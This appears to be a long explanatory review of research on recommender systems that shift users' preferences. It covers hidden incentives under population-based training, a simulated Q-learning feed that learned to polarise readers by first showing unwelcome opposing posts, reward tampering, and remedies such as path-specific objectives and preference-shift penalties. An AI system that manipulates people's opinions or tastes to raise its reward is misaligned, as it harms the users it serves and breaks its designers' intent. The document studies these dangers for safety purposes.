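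These rules let small advantages grow. If one type's loyalty is 3 points higher than each of the other nine types', that type appears in 69% of rounds, about 20 times as often as any one of the others. Loyalty rises by at most 0.03 points per appearance, so a type needs at least 100 appearances to build such a lead. Meanwhile, the network gets more training in predicting the users who appear most.

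The researchers ran 20 trials, each with 20 learners in separate copies of this world. They ran every trial from the same random seeds with and without population-based training, which selected the learners with the highest accuracy every ten rounds. With selection, accuracy rose faster, the mix of users and their interests changed faster, and interests moved further overall. After a few hundred rounds, a single type of user typically made up almost the entire audience.

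A more accurate feed would cause more drift even without an incentive to, because it keeps showing people what they already like. Krueger and colleagues therefore compared population-based training with ordinary training at equal accuracy. There was less drift with population-based training when accuracy was below about 60%, and more when it was higher. They concluded that only fairly strong learners can exploit the incentive. This is plausible, but the comparison can't establish it, because drift makes users easier to predict and so raises accuracy.

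The researchers said openly that they built the feed's influence on its users into the program. They based the rule about interests on evidence that people who have already seen a false news story rate it as more accurate, but they assumed that such people would also become more interested in similar stories. Their simulated users never get bored of a topic. The pattern also depended on starting with a fairly even mix of users and on loyalty changing faster than interests.

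The simulation shows that, if users are easy to change, a different training method with the same target can cause more drift. It provides no evidence that real readers change this way, or that any company's feed has learned to exploit such changes.

### Attempts to remove the incentive

As a remedy, Krueger and colleagues proposed context swapping, which moves every learner to a different copy of the environment after each round, in a fixed rotation. A learner that cooperates still takes the loss, but the next learner in that copy gets the benefit, so selection no longer favours the cooperator. A company might do the equivalent by reassigning users to a different version of the feed every day.

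In the unit tests, context swapping brought failures down to nearly the level of ordinary training. The main exception was a population of ten with selection after every round, where learners still cooperated up to 20% of the time. None of the Q-learners that used context swapping came to cooperate most of the time.

In the news feed, swapping learners between copies made no clear difference to how fast or how far users drifted when population-based training was used, and mainly made learning worse when it wasn't. The researchers thought this was because users in different copies develop different interests. A learner moved to another copy then has to learn what its new users like, and the best behaviour in one copy may be wrong in the next. Real groups of users would also differ, and they would talk to each other, whereas the method relies on the copies not affecting one another.

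Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022), in *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*, used the same news feed with 100 random seeds and a few changes, such as ten recommendations per round. Context swapping slowed the drift at first but led to more of it later. They attributed this to the variety of users each learner served, which slowed its learning but eventually made it more accurate. They also pointed out that swapping weakens the incentive but doesn't remove it, because each learner returns to the same users after a full rotation.

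Farquhar and colleagues derived their own method with causal influence diagrams. It leaves each learner with the same users and changes the score used for selection. The new score estimates how well each learner would have done if its users' interests had stayed as they were at the start, or had developed under random recommendations, so a learner gains nothing at selection from having changed those interests. They left loyalty out of this correction because they considered it acceptable for a feed to win loyalty through good service. Compared with ordinary population-based training, the method reduced the drift in interests with no meaningful loss of accuracy and added less than 15% to training time.

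Much of the drift remained. Even a feed that chose articles at random changed the simulated users somewhat, because they became more interested in whatever they saw. Farquhar and colleagues concluded that removing an incentive makes a system safe only if the system's unintended side effects are also harmless. Krueger and colleagues had similarly distinguished a system with no incentive to change people's preferences from one with an incentive to keep them fixed. They generally preferred the first, because they did not want to prevent people from changing their minds in response to good arguments.

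The corrected score also requires an estimate of what users would have wanted if the feed had shown them something else. In a simulation, the program can calculate this. Farquhar and colleagues note that on a live platform, experiments alone cannot reveal it once effects extend over more than one step. A company would therefore have to rely on a model of how its users' interests develop.

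## Would a recommender trained by reinforcement learning tamper with its users?

Most of the myopic learners that Krueger and colleagues tested exploited their influence on users only after the researchers added an outer layer of selection. A recommender trained by reinforcement learning to maximise clicks over many steps needs no such layer, because later clicks already count towards its reward. In *User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems*, Kasirzadeh and Evans (2023) studied whether such a system could learn to influence users' opinions or preferences to increase later engagement, which they call user tampering. They diagrammed the incentive, then trained a small recommender on simulated readers of political news.

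### From a recommendation to a later click

Their diagram is a causal influence diagram, a graph used to find what a decision-maker has reason to influence. Squares stand for decisions, diamonds for rewards and circles for all other variables. A solid arrow means one variable can affect another, and a dotted arrow into a square shows what the system knows when it decides.

Everitt, Carey and colleagues (2021) proved in *Agent Incentives* that, in such a graph, a system can have an incentive to influence a variable only if a chain of arrows runs from its decision, through that variable, to a reward. Even with such a chain, the incentive may be absent, because an arrow doesn't show how strong an effect is or whether it raises the reward. A graph can therefore rule out an incentive but can't establish one, as Everitt, Hutter and colleagues (2019) point out in *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions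 in Reinforcement Learning*.

Kasirzadeh and Evans use four variables at each time step:

- S, the recorded state, is what the platform has logged about the user, such as clicks on each kind of article over the past hour and the past day.
- A, the recommendation, is the system's decision, which depends on S alone.
- R, the reward, depends on how the recorded state has changed, so that a new click earns a point.
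- θ, the user's hidden opinions, covers interests and views that affect the user's clicks but do not appear in the log.

An engineer might leave out θ, since the system never observes it. Kasirzadeh and Evans include it because of cases like the following. Alice and Bob, two students, have each clicked on the same three articles about politics at their university. Alice is interested in politics, whereas Bob clicked because his friends were in the photographs. Their logs are identical, but Alice is more likely to click on an article about national politics. The diagram therefore needs an arrow from θ to the next recorded state. It also needs an arrow from A to the next θ, because what people read can change what interests them. Together, these two arrows create a new chain:

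A₁ → θ₂ → S₃ → R₂

Suppose a system makes one recommendation a day. Monday's recommendation shifts the user's opinions, which makes the user more likely to click on Tuesday's. The platform logs that click and the system gets its reward. The designers intended a shorter chain, A₁ → S₂ → R₁, in which the system shows something appealing and the user clicks on it. A myopic system has an incentive to use only the shorter chain, because only R₁, the reward for Monday's click, counts when it learns what to show on Monday.

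Kasirzadeh and Evans then give two definitions. Tampering is *learnable* if the system has an instrumental goal to affect the user's hidden opinions, meaning it can affect them and doing so would raise its expected reward. The chain of arrows meets only part of this requirement, because tampering is not learnable if no change of opinion would produce more clicks. A system *exploits* tampering if, in at least one situation, its learned policy makes a different recommendation than the policy it would have learned in a world where recommendations could not change users' preferences.

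The second definition is broader than the word "tampering" suggests. Suppose listeners tend to grow fond of jazz after hearing a few tracks. A myopic recommender could learn this pattern from its logs and offer jazz to someone who had ignored the first few tracks. If tastes were fixed, it would have stopped offering that person jazz, so it meets the definition even though it never accepted fewer clicks in order to change anyone's tastes.

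### Why most remedies for reward tampering do not carry over

AI safety researchers already had a name for something similar, reward tampering, in which a system raises its reward by altering the process that computes it. Everitt, Hutter and colleagues illustrated it with a grid world in which a program should bring diamonds, but not rocks, to a goal area. Certain squares control whether each object earns or loses a point. The best policy for a standard RL program is to set both objects to earn a point and then collect everything. Everitt and colleagues also suggested that social media might be a present-day case, if feeds do influence users' emotions to get more likes.

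Kasirzadeh and Evans argue that it is a mistake to equate user tampering with reward tampering. The comparison is natural because a user's response determines whether a recommendation is rewarded. But on a feed, a fixed rule converts behaviour into reward, and a click is worth one point both before and after the user's opinions change. The user is part of the environment in which the system acts, so changing the user alters how that environment will respond to future recommendations but not the scoring rule.

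This classification is partly a matter of choice. Everitt and colleagues acknowledge in their reward-tampering paper that it depends on which part of the environment one counts as the reward function. A designer who treats users as judges of quality could reasonably say that a feed tampers with its judges. The choice matters mainly because it affects which remedies are available.

Three of the remedies for reward tampering require that the hidden quantity behind the reward has no direct effect on what happens next in the environment. The first has the system foresee that its reward function may change but judge its plans by the current one. The second treats the user's wishes as a fixed unknown and uses feedback only as evidence about them. The third has the system pursue the reward function that its user would have given it if the system had followed a known safe policy. A recommender feed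 breaks the requirement because the hidden quantity is the user's opinions, which directly affect the next click. An engineer could remove this effect from the recorded state by deleting all traces of past clicks, but then the system could no longer learn what anyone likes.

The remaining, more promising remedy is to have the system plan as though its current reward function would never change, so that it has no reason to alter it. For a feed, this would mean first building a model of the user's preferences and then rewarding the recommender for the clicks the model predicts. Everitt and colleagues had proposed this in *Agent Incentives*. A real user who became angrier might click more, but the model's predictions would stay the same, so the system would gain nothing by making people angry. The model has to predict what the original user would have done, and Everitt and colleagues suggested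 training it on posts shown one at a time.

Kasirzadeh and Evans object that people also change for their own reasons. If someone takes up politics after a conversation with a friend, a feed based on an old model of their interests will keep showing them very little political content. The company could update the model from the user's recent behaviour, but the feed has influenced that behaviour too. Penalties for shifting preferences and the method of Farquhar and colleagues have the same problem.

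### A simulated feed that polarised its readers

To test whether a learner would exploit the incentive, Kasirzadeh and Evans simulated a feed that makes 30 recommendations in a row to one user. Each time, it picks a post from a left-wing, centrist or right-wing source. The five types of user start with the following probabilities of clicking on a post from each source.

| User | Left-wing post | Centrist post | Right-wing post |
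|---|---|---|---|
| Strong left | 0.40 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| Moderate left | 0.30 | 0.25 | 0.10 |
| Centrist | 0.20 | 0.40 | 0.20 |
| Moderate right | 0.10 | 0.25 | 0.30 |
| Strong right | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.40 |

The system doesn't receive these numbers, only counts of how many posts it has shown from each source and how many of them the user clicked. Each click earns one point, and later clicks count for almost as much as immediate ones.

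Whenever a left-wing user sees a right-wing post, the program multiplies the user's probability of clicking on left-wing posts by a random factor that averages more than 1. The same rule applies to right-wing users, with the sides swapped. The main text gives a cap of 0.75 on the probability, to stop users from clicking on everything from their own side, but the paper's appendix gives 1.0. Kasirzadeh and Evans based this rule on research by the sociologist Christopher Bail and colleagues, who found that seeing opposing views on social media can make people more polarised. That research concerned political attitudes, and the simulation adds the assumption that polarised people click more often on posts from their own side.

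Kasirzadeh and Evans trained the recommender with a simple form of Q-learning. They preferred it to the deep neural networks common in industry because it provably converges on the best policy. A deep network might settle on a good, harmless policy and miss a better one that tampers. After training, they ran the learned policy 10,000 times on each type of user.

With left-wing users, the policy spent roughly the first quarter of the sequence showing mostly left-wing and centrist posts, which revealed the users' political leaning. In the second quarter it showed mainly right-wing posts, although these users rarely clicked on them. In the second half it switched to left-wing posts, which the users were now much more likely to click. With right-wing users, it followed the same pattern with left and right reversed. The same three phases appeared when the researchers tested the policy on types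 of user absent from its training, including some with more extreme preferences.

The centrist was the exception, as the policy simply gave this user what they already liked. The polarising rule does not apply to centrists, so showing them posts they disliked would have gained nothing. Kasirzadeh and Evans take this as a sign that the policy had learned which users it could influence.

A worked illustration, with invented figures for the size of the effect, shows why the strategy pays. Take the strong-left user, and suppose that the system already knows who it is dealing with. If it shows 30 left-wing posts, it can expect 30 × 0.4 = 12 clicks. Suppose instead that it starts with eight right-wing posts, which the user clicks with probability 0.1, and that these raise the probability for left-wing posts to 0.75. (A rise of about 8% per post would be enough.) The expected total is then

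8 × 0.1 + 22 × 0.75 = 0.8 + 16.5 = 17.3 clicks.

If it took *n* preparatory posts to reach 0.75, the total would be 0.1*n* + 0.75(30 − *n*), or 22.5 − 0.65*n*. This is more than the 12 clicks the system would get without tampering as long as *n* is below about 16.2. Tampering would therefore get slightly more clicks if it took 16 preparatory posts (12.1), but fewer if it took 17 (11.45).

The incentive to tamper depends as much on the length of the sequence as on the size of the effect. If eight preparatory posts are enough, tampering gets more clicks only when the system counts at least 15 posts in total. Over 14 posts, it would get 5.3 clicks, compared with 5.6 without tampering. Judging whether a real platform's system has this incentive therefore requires knowing how far ahead its reward extends.

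Kasirzadeh and Evans also tested a crude baseline that picks sources at random for the first third of the sequence, then always shows the source with the highest click rate so far. It earned a similar total reward to the reinforcement learner, without any strategy for polarising users. They considered this a further reason for concern, because the learner kept converging on the tampering policy over several rounds of retraining even though policies that did not exploit tampering performed about as well.

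The comparison is too weak to show that a platform would lose little by forbidding tampering. About three of the baseline's ten random posts come from the opposing side, so the baseline polarises users by accident. If users could not change, it would get at most about 10 clicks from the strong-left user, two from the ten random posts and eight from the other 20. Since it performed about as well as a policy that made users more responsive, accidental polarisation probably supplied part of its reward. A better comparison would be the policy in the paper's second definition, which is trained where recommendations cannot change users, but the paper does not report training one.

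The simulation shows that ordinary Q-learning can discover a plan of this kind from clicks alone, without anyone programming it to manipulate people. The simulation can't show how often real feeds offer such an opportunity. For example, the system loses only a few clicks by showing eight unwelcome posts in a row because its simulated users cannot leave, whereas real users might close the app.

### Where platforms use reinforcement learning

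Kasirzadeh and Evans urged caution partly because, they wrote, major platforms such as Facebook had begun to adopt these systems. One source they cited, *Horizon* (Gauci, Conti and colleagues, 2018), describes Facebook's reinforcement learning software. RL models did replace older systems at Facebook, but the applications in that paper are sending notifications and streaming video, not choosing which posts appear in the News Feed.

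The notification system still had some features that cause concern. It retrained every day on data from its own decisions. In an A/B test it began level with the system it was meant to replace and soon overtook it. Horizon also includes a tool that checks whether a problem suits reinforcement learning by looking for a recorded feature that both responds to the system's actions and helps predict reward. If it finds none, engineers can use a simpler method. The pattern matches the chain in Kasirzadeh and Evans's diagram, but with recorded features in place of hidden opinions. Such a feature could be harmless, like the number of notifications a person has already received that day. But planning ahead is useful only where a system's actions change something that affects its later reward, so the applications best suited to RL are also the ones where tampering is possible.

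YouTube used reinforcement learning more directly to choose content. *Top-K Off-Policy Correction for a REINFORCE Recommender System* (Chen, Beutel and colleagues, 2018) describes a model in regular use there that chose from millions of videos. REINFORCE is a reinforcement learning method that makes a recommendation more likely if a high total reward followed it. The total covered the next 4 to 10 hours, so training could reward the model for influencing what a user watched later that day, but not for a change that took a month to affect viewing.

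Two other features of the system made an elaborate plan less likely. First, the model learned from logs that mostly recorded the choices of other recommenders. Chen and colleagues corrected for the difference between those choices and the new model's one recommendation at a time. To keep the estimates stable, they ignored how the new policy would change the situations that followed. The model could therefore learn which videos tended to be followed by more viewing under the old system, but it could not directly learn how a new sequence of its own choices would turn out. Second, the model was only one of many candidate generators, and a separate model ranked the videos they proposed.

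*Reinforcement Learning for Slate-based Recommender Systems* (Ie, Jain and colleagues, 2019) describes YouTube's existing homepage ranker as myopic and presents an attempt to replace its short-term target. A myopic ranker would tend to push down a video that the user was unlikely to watch, even if it would help change the user's tastes. The new method, SlateQ, ranked videos by the engagement expected over a user's later visits as well as the current one. The researchers tested it for three weeks on a small share of users, who had longer sessions than users with the existing ranker. This is the clearest public case of a large video platform testing a horizon of days, but the paper gives the limit only as "N days", so outsiders cannot tell how far ahead SlateQ counted engagement.

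More recent systems use reinforcement learning on a larger scale. Kuaishou, a Chinese short-video company, built a generative recommender called OneRec and trained it partly with reinforcement learning. By June 2025 it handled about a quarter of the requests in the main parts of Kuaishou's two apps and had raised the time people spent in them by 0.54% and 1.24%, according to the *OneRec Technical Report* (2025). But Matveev, Baikalov and colleagues point out in *Session-Level Optimization for Large-Scale Retrieval using REINFORCE with Multi-Step Off-Policy Correction* (2026) that this training makes OneRec agree with a reward model, the platform's ranker, and does not optimise long-term reward. A platform can therefore use reinforcement learning without training its recommender to plan ahead.

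Kuaishou's later *OneRec-V2 Technical Report* (2025) explains that a recommender can exploit errors in a reward model, and presents feedback from live users as safer because it reflects real preferences. For user tampering, however, live feedback is the riskier choice. Everitt and colleagues wanted to reward predicted clicks because, unlike live feedback, the predictions stay the same when the user changes. This difference matters only if the reward for one recommendation includes how the user responds to later ones.

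Matveev and colleagues at the Russian company VK report that the models that select candidates are still typically myopic. Their experimental music recommender adds up likes and listening over a whole session. Each later track counts for 10% less than the one before, so a like ten tracks ahead counts for about a third as much as an immediate one. In one version, the system simulates how a listener would respond to future tracks and picks the track with the highest predicted long-term return. This version is closer to deliberate planning than the deployed systems are, but they tested it on a public dataset with a model in place of real listeners.

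Nobody seems to have published a search for user tampering in any of these systems. Platforms mostly report viewing time, likes and time in the app. Like prediction accuracy, these measures can also rise because the users have changed. Chen and colleagues, for instance, found that one improvement left viewing time about the same but raised the number of videos watched by 0.53%, which they took to suggest that people were enjoying YouTube more.

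The simulation suggests looking for posts that a system shows to people who are unlikely to click on them, and who afterwards respond more strongly to something else. SlateQ estimated both the immediate appeal of each video and its long-term value, so engineers with a similar system could list the videos for which the two estimates differ most. Some of these would not be signs of tampering, since a recommender also shows people unfamiliar things to find out what they like. To tell the difference, a platform could withhold such videos from a random group of users and compare that group's opinions and later viewing with everyone else's.

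## Can unwanted changes in preferences be detected and penalised?

Making recommenders myopic would remove the reward for a long-term plan like the one in Kasirzadeh and Evans's simulation. But a feed can change its users, or narrow what they look at, without any plan.

### Feedback loops in short-sighted systems

Jiang, Chiappa and colleagues (2019), in *Degenerate Feedback Loops in Recommender Systems*, built a simple model of how this can happen. A user has a level of interest in each item, written μ, which can be positive or negative. When the feed shows the item, the user clicks with probability 1/(1 + e^(−μ)), which is 50% at an interest of 0 and 73% at an interest of 1. A click raises the interest by a small amount δ, and passing over the item lowers it by δ. The average change at each showing is therefore

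δ × (probability of a click − probability of no click)

With δ = 0.01, an interest of 1 rises by 0.0046 on average and an interest of −1 falls by the same amount, and each change makes the next one larger. If the interest always changed by the average amount, 500 showings would raise the chance of a click from 73% to about 99%, or lower it from 27% to below 1%.

Jiang and colleagues call an interest degenerate if it eventually moves arbitrarily far from where it began. They proved that, under mild conditions, interest in any item that the feed keeps showing will degenerate. Their simulation, however, draws δ at random between −0.01 and 0.01. When δ is negative, a click lowers interest, as when someone tires of a song, and the average change pushes interest back towards zero. The paper nevertheless states that interest in every item moves to an extreme.

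One simulation compared five recommenders, each showing five items at a time from a pool of 100. One chose at random, two learned from clicks by trial and error, one knew the user's exact interests and showed the five items they liked most, and one knew which interests would grow fastest. With every recommender except the random one, the items shown and the user's strongest interests soon narrowed to the five that reinforced themselves most. The recommender that knew the user's exact interests did not plan ahead at all, yet it changed them faster than the two that had to learn. Even the random recommender changed them, though slowly. The best remedies in the simulation were to keep trying unfamiliar items and to add new ones to the pool at a steady rate, which limits how often any single item appears.

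A feed can also make people behave more alike while their tastes stay the same. *How Algorithmic Confounding in Recommendation Systems Increases Homogeneity and Decreases Utility* (Chaney, Stewart and Engelhardt, 2017) simulated communities of 100 users with fixed preferences and measured how far the choices of similar users overlapped. If two people have each read ten articles and have four in common, the overlap is 4 of the 16 different articles, or 25%. With a recommender trained only once, the overlap rose slightly above what ideal recommendations would produce and then fell back. When the recommender was retrained at every step on behaviour that earlier recommendations had influenced, the overlap kept growing, with no matching gain for users.

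In both simulations, people end up choosing from a narrower range, so a platform that sees only clicks may not be able to tell whether their tastes have changed. Real behaviour is also less uniform than simulated behaviour. *A Simulation Framework for Studying Systemic Effects of Feedback Loops* (2025) cites research in which recommenders led individuals to explore more but concentrated overall demand on fewer items.

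### Forecasting a shift before release

A company can't observe its users' preferences directly, so to penalise a change in them it has to estimate that change, ideally before releasing the recommender that causes it. Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022) proposed a way to do this in *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*.

The method starts from ordinary logs of what each user saw and chose. The researchers assume that users tend to pick the items that best match their preferences, with some randomness, and they express this assumption as a formula called a choice model. A neural network estimates a user's present preferences from their history, and the choice model uses this estimate to predict the user's next choice. Training adjusts the network until these predictions fit the logs.

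The trained network can then simulate users. To test a new recommender, the program has it recommend some items, draws a choice from the predicted probabilities, adds the items and the choice to the history, and estimates the preferences again. Repeating this forecasts how people's preferences would develop under a recommender that nobody has used yet.

Carroll and colleagues listed a few preference shifts they were willing to trust, which they called safe shifts, instead of trying to define a bad one. They then measured how far a new recommender departed from these. One baseline is the user's initial preferences. The other is the preferences the user would develop if the feed picked items at random, which they called natural preference shifts. They would rather have used the preferences of someone who could see and absorb all the available content, but no such person exists.

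The distance from a safe shift is

D = Σₜ E[xₜ · uₜ − xₜ · uₜˢᵃᶠᵉ]

Here xₜ is the item the user chooses at step t, uₜ is their preferences at that step under the new recommender, and uₜˢᵃᶠᵉ is the preferences they would have had under the safe shift. Multiplying an item by a set of preferences gives its value to someone with those preferences, and E means the average over chance. D is the sum of the differences between the value of each choice the user would make under the new recommender, judged by their preferences at that step, and the value of the same choice judged by the safe preferences. It is large when people come to enjoy things they would otherwise not have cared for.

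The penalised recommender is trained to raise the sum of three numbers: engagement, the value of the same choices under users' initial preferences, and their value under the preferences users would have developed with a random feed. The table shows its results when the researchers used the true rules for how the simulated users changed.

| | Myopic | RL | Penalised myopic | Penalised RL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
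| Engagement | 5.71 | 7.49 | 6.20 | 5.28 |
| Same choices valued by initial preferences | 1.99 | −0.08 | 3.61 | 6.21 |
| Same choices valued by preferences under a random feed | 2.01 | −1.09 | 3.10 | 4.57 |

Ordinary RL got the most engagement, but its choices had slightly negative value under the users' initial preferences. The penalty cut its engagement by about 30%, from 7.49 to 5.28, and raised the value of its choices under the initial preferences from −0.08 to 6.21. Measured from the initial preferences, D was 7.57 for ordinary RL and 3.72 for the myopic system, so short-sightedness roughly halved the shift. With the penalty, RL had a D of −0.93. D can be negative because it isn't a true distance, and a negative value means that the choices were worth more under the users' initial preferences than under their later ones.

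The penalised systems were trained to raise the terms in the last two rows, so the improvement there is expected. The table shows how much the penalty reduces engagement, but it can't show that users were better off.

A company would not know the true rules and would have to rely on the learned model. When the researchers trained the penalised RL system entirely on that model's simulated users, it did nearly as well, scoring 5.48 for engagement and 5.61 by initial preferences. The model also correctly ranked the penalised system above the unpenalised one. But it overestimated ordinary RL's value by initial preferences, putting it at 1.28 when the true figure was −0.08. An overestimate is worrying in a safety check because it makes a manipulative recommender look less harmful than it is.

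The users were simulated, and Carroll and colleagues say they set up the experiment so that RL would manipulate them. Preferences were points on a circle, and users whose preferences lay in certain regions chose more consistently, so a feed could gain engagement by shifting preferences there. The method also depends on the choice model. It worked fairly well when that model was somewhat wrong, but real people may depart from the formula in ways nobody has thought to test. *Reactive Users vs. Social Recommender Systems* (2025), for example, models users who sometimes deliberately ignore recommendations to keep their preferences from changing much. A choice model that treated every ignored video as disliked would estimate these users' preferences wrongly.

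### Removing the reward for changing someone

A penalty lowers a system's score when it shifts users' preferences. Path-specific objectives instead give the system no credit for the shift. The corrected score that Farquhar and colleagues tested on the simulated news feed comes from this more general method.

"Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives" calls part of the world "delicate" if it is hard to write a reward for and easy to harm by deliberate action. A person's political beliefs might be an example. The method takes a causal influence diagram and cuts the paths by which the system's action can reach the delicate part. It then calculates the reward as if that part had developed in some default way. Designers can set the default by simulating a policy they trust, by using a rule about how the delicate part usually changes, or by freezing it as it is.

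In the paper's example, an agent wants to reach an ice cream before it melts. The long way earns 1 point because the ice cream has mostly melted by the time the agent arrives. The short way earns 10, but a person is standing on the path. An ordinary agent pushes the person into the river to get the 10 points. A path-specific agent calculates its reward as if the person were still on the path, in which case the short way earns nothing, so it goes the long way. Here a designer could instead set a penalty of 11 points for pushing people, but nobody knows how to write an equivalent list of penalties for changing what a person believes or likes.

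We can compare the two approaches using an invented example. A feed shows Nadia one video on each of two evenings. She values a chess video at 5 and a celebrity gossip video at 3, but if she watches gossip on the first evening, she will value it at 9 on the second.

| Plan | Value to her at the time | Value by her original tastes |
|---|---|---|
| Chess twice | 5 + 5 = 10 | 5 + 5 = 10 |
| Gossip twice | 3 + 9 = 12 | 3 + 3 = 6 |

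Ordinary RL shows gossip twice. A penalised feed that uses only her original tastes as its baseline adds the two columns, gets 20 for chess and 18 for gossip, and shows chess. A path-specific feed that freezes her tastes at the start uses only the last column and also shows chess. Now suppose the first gossip video raises her value for the second to 13. The penalised feed now gets 16 + 6 = 22 for gossip and shows it, because the gain in engagement is larger than the penalty. The path-specific feed still compares 6 for gossip with 10 for chess, so it still shows chess.

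They can also disagree when the feed is not the cause of a change. Suppose the feed shows chess on the first evening, and the next day a friend gets Nadia interested in gossip, raising the value she places on it from 3 to 6. A path-specific feed that freezes her tastes again at each decision shows gossip, because she now values gossip at 6 and chess at 5. The penalised feed adds her original values, which gives 9 for gossip and 10 for chess, so it stays with chess. If it also adds her values under the random-feed baseline, in which the friend would have had the same effect, both videos score 15.

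Updating the baseline like this has the problem that Kasirzadeh and Evans raised, because the new baseline includes the feed's own effects. In the ice cream problem, an agent that knocks the person into the river by mistake then takes the short way. Farquhar and colleagues consider this sensible, since the person is already in the river. On a feed, updating the baseline would let small accidental shifts in preferences build up, with each one becoming the starting point for the next.

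### Which self should judge?

Both methods must treat some version of the user as the standard. Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024) asked in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* whether any version is the right one to use. In one example, Alice has health problems and tells her AI assistant to refuse any future request for unhealthy food. Later she tells it to ignore that instruction and order fast food. The assistant must go against either the earlier Alice or the later one.

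Standard methods assume a single, fixed reward function. The 2024 paper instead uses a separate reward function for each state of mind θ the person might be in, and lets the system's actions change θ. "Maximise reward" is then an incomplete instruction, because the same action may receive different rewards in different states of mind.

The paper's main example is Bob, whom a system can turn into a conspiracy theorist by showing him conspiracy content. Bob currently rates this content at −100 each time, but would rate it at +100 as a conspiracy theorist. If each step is scored by Bob's rating at the time, the system's total is −100 after the first step, zero after the second and positive from the third. The paper compares eight possible standards, which the table gives in plain words, with what each implies if Bob starts out disliking conspiracies.

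| Whose judgement counts | Does the system convert Bob? | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Bob at each moment | Yes, given three steps or more | Rewards making him easier to please |
| Bob at the end | Yes, even in one step | Ignores what he wanted before |
| Bob at the start | No | Holds him to old views, even bad ones |
| Bob as he would have become without the system | No | Gives up on helping him do better than that |
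| Bob at each moment, if the system leaves his development unchanged | No | May allow almost no action |
| Bob now, looking one step ahead | No | Misses harm that comes later |
| One version of Bob picked in advance | Depends on the version | Someone has to pick |
| Every possible Bob, each of whom must do at least as well as without the system | No | Often allows only inaction |

Carroll and colleagues place both the 2022 penalty and path-specific objectives close to the fourth standard, which handles Bob's case well but can fail in others. They adapt an example from the philosopher Derek Parfit in which a man's greatest ambition is to be a poet, though he would hate the life once he had it. Left alone, he would never try. A system that evaluates outcomes by his undisturbed preferences has a reason to push him into poetry and keep him there, miserable, even though its objective was meant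 to protect him from influence.

A recommender that optimises only one step ahead will promote clickbait, which gets a click now but loses the user's trust later. YouTube explored longer time horizons partly to avoid this. But a longer horizon can also reward the recommender for slowly tampering with users' preferences, so no horizon is safe against every kind of influence.

Mathematics alone cannot determine which standard to use. Bob's case looks easy because most readers distrust the conspiracy theorist's judgement. If the numbers stayed the same but the system instead got a reluctant student to sit through music lessons that the student later came to love, many people would side with the later self. The researchers designed these toy cases to break each rule. The cases prove that all eight standards can go wrong or become too cautious to be useful, but not how often that would happen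 on a feed that recommends films, where most changes of taste may be harmless.

### Preferences about preferences

One response is to ask people how they want to change. Ashton and Franklin (2022), in *Solutions to preference manipulation in recommender systems require knowledge of meta-preferences*, criticise both the 2022 penalty and path-specific objectives for leaving this out. One of them dislikes mushrooms but wants to enjoy them, to avoid missing out on so much good food. If a recipe feed brought about this change, it would add to D just as an unwelcome change would, because mushroom recipes are worth little by that person's initial preferences. Ashton and Franklin point out that a recommender can also wrong people by keeping them stuck with tastes they want to lose.

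Ashton and Franklin suggest that a feed could warn people about an item's likely effect before showing it, as film ratings do for content. It could also tell users what it has inferred they like, so that someone whose history suggests a passion for 1970s musicals could reply that this was a one-off. Both ideas require the system to predict its effect on the user, or at least to describe its model of the user in words. Few people would want to answer such questions many times a day. Ashton and Franklin also admit that a recommender might change what people want to want, and then shift their ordinary preferences with their full consent.

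Kanwal and Tran (2026), in *Constructive Alignment*, try to turn such wishes into limits on what a system may do. They divide preferences into layers, from momentary wants through practical goals and identity to abstract values. The system may pursue the user's well-being only through policies that meet certain constraints. One limits the total conflict between layers over time. Another requires that the user, looking back from the end, would not have preferred some readily available alternative. They reject the last standard in the table above because a system can always meet it by doing nothing, so in practice the standard would often favour inaction.

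Neither bound rules out the problem it is meant to solve. Someone who wants to read novels but watches short videos all evening has a conflict between layers. The system could end the conflict by helping them read, or by wearing down their wish to read until they no longer care about novels. The proposed formula measures only the size of the disagreement, so it scores the two outcomes alike. Judging the changes in retrospect relies on the person's final preferences, which the system has helped to shape. That is how Bob came to be converted in one step. Kanwal and Tran offer their mathematics as a sketch and report no experiment.

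*Moral Change or Noise?* (2025) addresses a similar question about moral judgements that people revise over time. It suggests that AI should follow a change when the later judgement is well formed, and may ignore a change when the person did not weigh all the information. This test is reasonable, but applying it requires knowing why someone changed their mind, which click logs do not record.

### Impulse and reflection

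Clicks are a poor guide even to what people want now. *Recommended Selves* (2026) notes that a viewer who considers an eye-catching video a waste of time leaves the same record as one who doesn't object to it. *Functional Misalignment in Human-AI Interactions on Digital Platforms* (2026) argues that this record also favours impulse over reflection, because clicks and views mostly capture quick, emotional reactions.

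Anwar, Dhillon and Schoenebeck (2024), in *Recommendation and Temptation*, try to separate the two motives. Each item has an enrichment value u, which is what the user gets out of it, and a temptation value v, which is its pull in the moment. The user picks the option with the highest score:

choice score = λu + (1 − λ)v

The weight λ measures how much enrichment matters when someone chooses. Anwar and colleagues assume that enrichment matters more when people rate an item afterwards, since rating takes more thought. Comparing ratings with choices can then show how much of an item's appeal is temptation. According to *Recognising the importance of preference change* (2022), however, companies have largely dropped ratings because ratings predict behaviour less well. If Anwar and colleagues are right, ratings are worse predictors partly because they contain information that behaviour doesn't.

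The model also accounts for what else the user could be doing. One of the authors rented *Lawrence of Arabia* on DVD and returned it unwatched four months later, then finally saw it on a 15-hour flight, with little else to do. As an invented example, take a user with λ = 0.4 and two possible recommendations, a demanding documentary (u = 9, v = 1) with a score of 4.2 and a good comedy (u = 6, v = 5) with a score of 5.4. If the alternative is scrolling through another app (u = 1, v = 7), which scores 4.6, the user will turn down the documentary and scroll, getting a u of only 1. Recommending the comedy is better because they will watch it and get 6. But if the alternative is revising for an exam (u = 10, v = 1), which also scores 4.6, the user will choose the comedy over revision, even though revision has the higher u. The feed should then offer the documentary, which they will turn down, or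 nothing.

In simulations and on a public dataset of film ratings, this approach beat recommenders that ignored temptation. It does not deal with changing preferences, because every item keeps the same enrichment and temptation values.

*Mitigating Problematic Social Media Use through Paired Recommender Systems with Contrasting Objectives* (Livella, Bolis and colleagues, 2026) simulates users who can form habits. Each user combines a habitual system, which repeats actions that were rewarded before, with a planning system, which takes future consequences into account. The recommender also has two parts. One earns a point when the user accepts a recommendation, and the other earns a point when the user stays away and loses one when a session runs long.

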